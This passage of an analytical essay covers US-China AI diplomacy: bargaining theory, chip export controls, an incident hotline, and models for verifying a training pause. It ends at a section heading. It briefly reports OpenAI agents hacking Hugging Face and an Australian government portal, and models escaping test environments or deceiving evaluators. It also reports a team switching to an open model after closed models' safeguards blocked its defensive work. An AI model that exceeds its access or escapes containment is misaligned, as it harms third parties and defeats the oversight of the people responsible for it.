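In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Two of his answers also apply to an AI race, which, like war, is a costly contest with no court to settle it.

One reason is that each side may overrate its own chances of winning. Neither can rely on the other's estimate, because states have an incentive to exaggerate their strength when bargaining. Suppose a state will accept an agreement only if it keeps at least 85% of the chance of winning it thinks it would have without one. If American officials put their chance at 80%, they need at least 68%. If Chinese officials put theirs at 40%, they need at least 34%. Together they need 102%, so no agreement can satisfy both governments, although both would like to avoid the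 risk.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which arises when one side will later have both the power and a reason to break the bargain. If the two governments agree that the odds are 80 to 20, any agreement that leaves the United States with a chance between 68% and 83% is better for both than a race. But a treaty can fix the size of a training run much more easily than either side's odds. During a freeze on training, American companies could go on building data centres and improving their algorithms, and a later president could end the freeze from a stronger position. Trump's quick repeal of Biden's AI order gives Chinese negotiators some grounds to worry about this.

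Under a common ceiling, the Americans would have the same worry about China. Once China caught up, the United States would have only an even chance of winning, less than the 68% it needs. China could promise not to exploit this, but it would have little reason to keep that promise. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining can break down when power shifts quickly and by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In this example the shift is 30 percentage points, and the two sides save only 15 by not racing.

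Concern about relative gains, meaning how a state fares against its rival, makes agreement harder still. A state may refuse a deal that would leave it better off because its rival would gain more. Powell argued in 1991 that states have reason to worry about this when a rival could turn its extra gain into force. Duncan Snidal argued the same year that the concern is strongest when only two states matter. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well, since a model that writes good software may also be able to break into a rival's computers, and two countries dominate the field.

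China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a similar point in diplomatic language after the September summit. He said fairness between the two countries meant rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

All this assumes that Chinese leaders want to win the same race as the Americans. That is uncertain, because their industrial plans depend less on the most powerful models. Even if they don't, they would object to depending on a rival for chips, and most of their public complaints are about chips and access.

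### What China asks for

Chinese proposals on AI put access ahead of restraint. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. It started a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Chinese officials present the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

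Beijing still wants the United Nations to have the central role. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, repeated this in late September while calling the talks with Washington an "important pathway". In October Wang went a little further and said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such rules could include a limit on frontier models, but Wang did not mention one.

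China's opposition to a slowdown is less clear than Trump has suggested. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that leaving AI exactly where it is was "China's position also". Standing next to him a few hours later, Xi did not say this and talked about keeping AI under human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry had already condemned the "fearmongering" in Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry was objecting to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing down.

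Chinese regulators worry about many of the same dangers as Amodei. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, written by a national standards committee, lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. However, the framework is only guidance. The binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under these rules, officials can inspect training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch.

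Zhao points out that no outside evaluator has a continuing right to be inside a Chinese lab while it trains a model. Amodei wants evaluators to have that right in American labs. The rules are also weaker when a company releases an open model, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Publishing the weights may not count as offering a service, and the developer can't take them back.

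China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to favour open models, which spread Chinese technology abroad and weaken the market for the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also argues for open models on security grounds. When OpenAI's agents attacked his platform in July, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. One case doesn't settle whether open models are safer overall, because attackers can download them too.

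Chinese companies have interests of their own. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, and another developer, Moonshot, has reportedly moved towards a listing. Investors who want growth push these companies to release products faster, but a shortage of money for compute can force them to postpone or shrink a training run. Zhao therefore thinks that financial pressure alone can't explain why a developer would support or oppose a slowdown.

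The Chinese government has been more specific about chip controls than about any limit on AI. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. After the summit, Wang complained that certain forces in the United States had stretched the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, as ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026) reports.

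### Protecting a lead without a treaty

Chip controls let the United States slow China's AI development without limiting American developers, though American chipmakers lose some sales. A president can impose the controls without the consent of the Senate or China.

The Trump administration still allows some chip sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence. Until November, Chinese companies could also rent more powerful chips in other countries. US officials had advised that export rules did not cover rented computing power, because the data centre's owner ships nothing to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law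 firm WilmerHale, calls the new rule restricting such rentals a significant change from that advice.

The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed that takes the precision of the calculations into account. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

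A Chinese developer that rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia is over the threshold, even if it goes through an intermediary or spreads its work across several linked sites. Chips installed years ago can also need a new authorisation if their use changes. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, so it is aimed mainly at AI development.

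Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Chinese developer will have few legal ways to rent 750 chips' worth of compute. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold is too low to allow a serious training run on rented hardware.

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, describes the rule more narrowly, as a way to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to publish it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule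 in court could cite that request.

The controls affect both governments' willingness to sign a limit. If they raise the American chance of winning from 80% to 85%, the smallest chance that the United States would accept under an agreement rises from 68% to about 72%. By the same arithmetic, China should settle for less because its prospects without an agreement are worse. Taken alone, this effect would make China easier to bring into a treaty, at least on American terms.

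A limit that left US export controls on chips in place would not relieve China's main complaint, and it would impose a second restriction on Chinese developers, who are already short of chips. Each new control also makes it harder for Beijing to believe an American promise not to exploit a freeze, because it is evidence that Washington will use its advantages when it can.

In the long run, the controls may also strengthen China's position if there is no treaty. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is consistent with his view. If that industry catches up, the United States will lose this means of slowing China and have no treaty to replace it.

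### The incidents behind the warning channel

Before any agent escaped, American and Chinese officials had already agreed to talk about AI. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they worried mostly that others would get hold of dangerous models. Bessent said the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld a model called Mythos from public release because hackers might exploit it.

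The attack on Hugging Face in July added the danger of harm that nobody intended. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. On 1 September China's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping the closed environments where developers test them. Later that month Bessent named uncontrollable agents among the threats the two countries needed to discuss, and the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

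Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the proposed hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a situation in which it might help. An AI agent accidentally gets into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. The affected government sees an intrusion from its main rival and has no obvious way to tell whether someone ordered it. If it assumes someone did, it may retaliate, leaving both countries worse off.

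A warning is much easier to agree on than a limit because both sides want to avoid the mistake it is meant to prevent, whoever is ahead. They gain about equally, and neither gains anything it could later use as a weapon. Either government can also stop using the warning channel at any time and be no worse off than before, whereas a state that had kept to a freeze for two years could not get those years back.

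A warning channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government could also lie over the channel, blaming an escaped AI agent for an attack its own hackers had carried out on purpose. The channel would be most useful if the two governments shared enough technical detail to rule out such lies, but that is the detail their companies and intelligence agencies most want to keep secret.

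### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments' first agreement on AI was narrow. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had held a round of AI talks in Geneva that May, but little followed under either Biden or Trump until the Beijing summit in May 2026.

After that summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent had said much the same. But two summaries of the White House fact sheet, Business Standard's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran deal* and Tekin's (2026) *Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China*, cover trade, Iran and North Korea and do not mention AI. The omission may just mean that trade was the better news at home.

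The two governments' accounts of the September summit in Washington are much closer. Both announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS News that its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

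Some differences remained. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that a Chinese spokesperson replied that Beijing "respects the US side's wording" and went on using the old term. Wang's account of the summit included a promise to jointly prevent the misuse of AI and a remark that the countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", which reads like another objection to chip controls. The remark also shows how each government can describe the same meeting to suit its own case.

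Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would sit at each end of the line. If only attacks on infrastructure count, developers will seldom have to admit anything, but a rule that covered every escaped agent would regularly show each government its rival's failures.

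Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next day he told CNBC that the leaders had instead agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent's wording left the scope uncertain. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. He also did not explain what it means for a human to be involved. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approves a list of targets in the morning and leaves the rest to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points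 out that the two governments have not said how the understanding will work in practice.

The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. Beijing may well accept what Bessent described, since Chinese diplomats have asked for human control over weapons before. But the public evidence of an agreement so far comes from only one side, which calls for some caution after the confusion over "super intelligence".

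| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | How either side would check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol", according to Bessent | A government dialogue on AI | Topics and timetable |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same, plus a promise to prevent misuse | What counts as an incident, and what to report |
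| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control | "Major", "involved", and any monitoring |

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's report describes one, though the leaders' meeting may have counted as the session, which is how The Korea Times interpreted the American fact sheet in September.

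### Why the lead survives every agreement

None of these agreements restricts training runs or the supply of chips. The promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions concern how armed forces use AI, so a company can keep building more powerful models while its government honours both. They also change little for the American armed forces, whose policy already requires human judgement over the use of force. The incident channel would oblige each government to admit some failures, which could embarrass a developer without slowing it down.

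The dialogue comes closest to affecting the lead, because American officials might reveal something useful by explaining how they test models. But testing methods mainly help find dangers in a model, and would help a Chinese developer much less than training methods or another 100,000 chips.

Bessent made the same distinction when he told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American labs needed to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump had asked AI companies not to slow down only weeks before he agreed to the incident channel, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Their actions in November fit these statements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS filed the rule on rented chips three days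 before the Shenzhen meeting and that it took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent's department had helped write the rule while he was leading the AI talks with China.

The timing may have been an accident. American officials had worked on the rule for a long time, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job in a scandal over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, so Congress was about to scrutinize chip sales. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway and welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Evidently neither government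 makes cooperation on warnings depend on a truce over chips.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve AI talks with Beijing. But Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Zhao expects the dialogue to begin with incident reports, runaway agents and criminal misuse, and thinks it could later cover AI in nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure. So far only outside experts have proposed those later topics.

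Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle the tariff cuts they discussed in September and decide what happens when their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. BIS is accepting comments on the chip rule until 19 January, so Chinese officials will probably raise it in Miami while there is still some chance of changing it.

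## Can either side trust the other to keep an agreement?

Even if a limit suited both the United States and China, each would need a way to tell whether the other was keeping to it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thinks the United States would have none. In September 2026 he told Fox News that AI was unlike the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press. Ronald Reagan's motto for dealing with the Soviets had been "trust, but verify".

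In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, from May, Sacks called talks with Beijing worthwhile, though he expected limited results. But he objects to slowing down. He put the American lead at only six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he predicted that China would "race ahead" during a pause.

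Some Chinese commentators have the opposite worry. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

Whether Sacks is right depends a good deal on what an agreement limits, because some kinds of cheating need a building full of chips and others need only a few researchers and a small computer.

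### What inspectors would have to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs. Ideally, a treaty would ban dangerous AI directly, but the paper argues that this is unworkable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly.

New chips are the easiest part to check, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would need access to Chinese factories too, since China makes some AI chips itself.

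Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to fill ten data centres with 100,000 chips each. Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them.

Satellites can help find a hidden data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment.

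| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite would see | Can it find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Hardly ever |

In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip detection limit is based on that single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The limit also applies only if nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

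*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme way of hiding 100,000 chips. The main obstacle is that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are very hard to do underwater. A rival would be most likely to notice during construction, when the builders would need pressure vessels from a few manufacturers and ships to lay power cables. Repairs would be much easier in an old mine, and builders could pass off the construction as ordinary mining.

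The number of chips a cheat needs also falls over time. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slowest of those rates, the number needed for an equally good model would fall to 10,000, about the limit of satellite detection, in a little over two years. At the fastest, it would fall that far in about seven months. Unless a treaty kept lowering its threshold or restricted research as well, its checks would gradually stop working.

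Inspectors know where the chips in a registered data centre are, but they have to find out what the chips are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous checks on site. If the checks could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors could enforce a shutdown today, but it would also stop those chips from running chatbots and other services that the treaty allows.

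*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six less drastic methods that could back one another up. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these last three fairly soon, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal those accomplices are. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

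Inspectors already know how to visit data centres, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that a treaty might need later. Remote video inspections are fairly well established, while audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers are new. The November rule on rented chips gives American officials a new reason to develop such audits.

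Research would be the hardest thing to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that developers made about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need a lot of computing power to find out which ones were useful.

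Inspectors could also monitor the researchers, through interviews and rewards for informers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to make this practical. The US financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This approach will become less useful if AI systems do most of the research, because they are easy for a developer to copy and harder to detect than people.

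Sacks's claim is therefore too broad. A rival with satellites, chip records and a few informers would have a good chance of noticing a secret training run on 100,000 chips, and a cap on training compute is mainly meant to prevent runs of that size. His claim is stronger for a ban on research, or for a limit so low that 1,000 chips could break it. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out Sacks's main worry, which is how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

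### When inspection is itself a threat

Better technology would help only if governments let inspectors use it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) apply Fearon's question about war to arms races, asking why rivals so seldom make a deal that would spare them both the cost. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

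The two political scientists argue that inspectors can learn too much. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also find out how to attack it. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, but the access becomes dangerous once that chance exceeds 40%, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

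Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use the information to help overthrow him. The inspections never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count without permission. A limit on the number of very large data centres might be easier to agree on for the same reason, since satellites can photograph the buildings but can't show what the chips inside them are doing.

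Limits on AI are hard to verify without exposing secrets. The same chips can do banned training or run a permitted chatbot, so inspectors would have to check how the chips are used as well as count them. But the data centre they inspect may also hold the weights of a company's best model, its customers' data, and work for the armed forces. A rival that stole the weights could catch up without doing the research.

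Inspection could cost the leading country part of its lead, since a Chinese inspector who learned how an American lab trains its models might save Chinese developers months of work. After the September summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. He was ruling out closer cooperation with China on AI in general, and letting in inspectors would go further than anything he had agreed to. He also put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most measurements suggest, and a president who believes the lead is that long will think he has more to lose by opening up.

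China's government would have other reasons to refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for closed governments, because it can expose corruption, economic weakness or dissent that a free press would already have reported. Inspectors might also find American chips sold to China without permission.

Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal less. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world:

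1. The device copies all the data going in and out and turns each piece into a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks whether the data fit the work that the operator declared, without showing them to the inspectors.

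The inspectors could check a random sample of records rather than all of them. If an operator had misreported one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Each side could also watch the other's part of the process, so neither would have to trust a processor that only the other had examined.

The device is so far only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make the results of secret work hard to send out through the cables, but it would not prevent the work itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying results out of the building, and the device would not help find an undeclared data centre.

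Inspectors might have to enter a military base at short notice to search for one, and they could see much else while there. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, and the state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used that power.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make governments more willing to take such risks. When a new leader takes over or unrest breaks out, a rival that previously expected deception may gamble on an agreement with intensive inspections. A change of president or party leader could therefore make a treaty possible even if the technology doesn't improve.

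### How long it takes to catch a leader that stops

Inspectors only need to discover a breakout early enough for the other country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long that response window is and how much monitoring it requires. In the model, two countries pause frontier development for 36 months while continuing safety research, and either could secretly break the pause. Gan, an economist, wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause.

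The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by studying published work or copying what a better model does. If the leader halts, there is less left to learn as the follower gets closer. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. The symbol δ is the share of the remaining gap that learning closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm.

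If u is 3.9 and δ is 13.2%, the follower at first closes about 17% of the original gap per month, a rate that would close it in six months. But the rate falls to 10% when half the gap is left and to about 3% near the end, when nearly all the progress comes from the follower's own research. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months.

Gan takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the formula does not prove that China would need a year. Gan uses it to calculate how much the follower must be learning from the leader for both figures to be true. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from the leader. That fits the evidence that Chinese developers rely on distillation, but nobody has measured the share directly. A follower that learned nothing from the leader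 would catch up in about six months.

The catch-up time also shrinks during the pause, even if both countries obey. They stop improving their models, so the gap between the models stays the same, but they keep installing chips, so a breakout that starts later can use more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than it has grown recently. On that assumption, after 12 months of full compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after 24 months it could catch up in 5.7.

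### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Each country can keep the agreement or secretly advance. The table gives its payoff before the cost of monitoring.

| This country | Its rival | Name of the outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | Cooperation | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | Breakout | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | Race | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | Waiting | 0.6 |

Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and gives each country half the control, worth 2, unless one of them breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if they cooperate and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if they race.

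The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both advance. Monitoring can change that because a country that discovers in time that the other is cheating will restart its own programme. Its threat to restart is credible because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. Restarting reduces the cheating country's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

Suppose that inspectors expose a continuing breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

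3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

The cost of monitoring drops out because each country pays it whether or not it cheats. Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 / 2.2, and taking logarithms gives the minimum amount of monitoring:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 to deter cheating. At that value, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to expose a breakout and would have only a 32% chance of exposing it in time. That chance is enough in this model because a cheat risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

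There is also a maximum, since neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 for every unit of m. So

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

The two bounds are equal when the response window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterrence requires giving up more than the agreement is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause, and after that at least one country would do better to refuse.

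These bounds might not satisfy a cautious government. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. To have a 50% chance of catching it, the two countries would need 0.058 findings a month at the start, already slightly more than either would accept. A 90% chance would require 0.19 findings a month. On these numbers, Sacks would be right if verification had to make detection nearly certain, but a much lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

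### What changes the date

| Change to the example | Response window needed | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
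| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | Month 10.9 |

Matched safety research lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, so each country has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. The agreement does not really fail at month 31.8, because the pause is then so close to its end that a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a longer window than the 12 months they have on the first day.

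A narrower lead also means that deterrence requires more monitoring. The minimum amount is 0.383 divided by the window, so halving the window doubles it. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind but relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would accept. If the two countries' models were equally good, a secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead. An agreement could then work only if a small lead gave no decisive advantage.

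A pause would therefore be easier to police while the United States was clearly ahead than after China had caught up. American efforts to preserve the lead could help by prolonging that period. In Gan's model, the follower takes 2.9 months longer to catch up if it learns from the leader at half the rate, and 1.3 months longer if its research capacity grows at half the rate. Better protection against distillation would have roughly the first effect and stricter chip controls roughly the second, although both would also add to China's grievances.

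A large lead can still make the agreement less attractive to the follower. Gan's example assumes that each country would get half the control in a race. If the leader expected 60%, the agreement would hold only until month 2.9, because the follower would gain less from keeping it. With an 80:20 split, the same formulas require a window of about 22 months, so the agreement could not start. The follower would be more tempted to cheat than the leader, for much the same reason that China might reject a freeze.

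### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the numbers as illustrations and says he has no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. A treaty that also stopped countries from adding chips would remove the main reason the window shrinks.

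The leader's ability to cheat gets less attention. Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the agreement might hold only until month 12.4. Chinese leaders would have good reason to ask about this, since they would start from behind.

The result also depends heavily on how the model defines a successful breakout, which is the follower overtaking the leader's frozen AI models. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's advantage would be temporary, so it would matter only if the follower could use it while it lasted, perhaps in a cyberattack.

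Greater fear of AI can make a pause both more valuable and harder to enforce. In the AI Futures Project scenario on which Gan bases the model, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%. A leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to race would not deter anyone. Safety research eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

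The model assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a government might mistake an unusual power bill for evidence of a secret data centre, or refuse to reveal how its spies found a real one. Either problem would make it harder to respond in time.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the damage that inspection could do to a country's security. Coe and Vaynman do nearly the opposite, treating the budget for inspectors as negligible and the exposure of secrets as the main harm. If each country valued those secrets at about three-quarters of what it spent on monitoring, the two together would rule out Gan's agreement from the first day.

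## When have leading states accepted limits on other technologies?

Leading states have signed some limits on technologies that mattered to them and refused others. The five cases compared here are the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy, the 1963 and 1996 nuclear test bans, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the 1982 and 1994 rules for deep seabed mining. For each case, the comparison covers who led, what the limit would have done to the lead, how the parties could check compliance, and what happened.

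### Battleships, 1922

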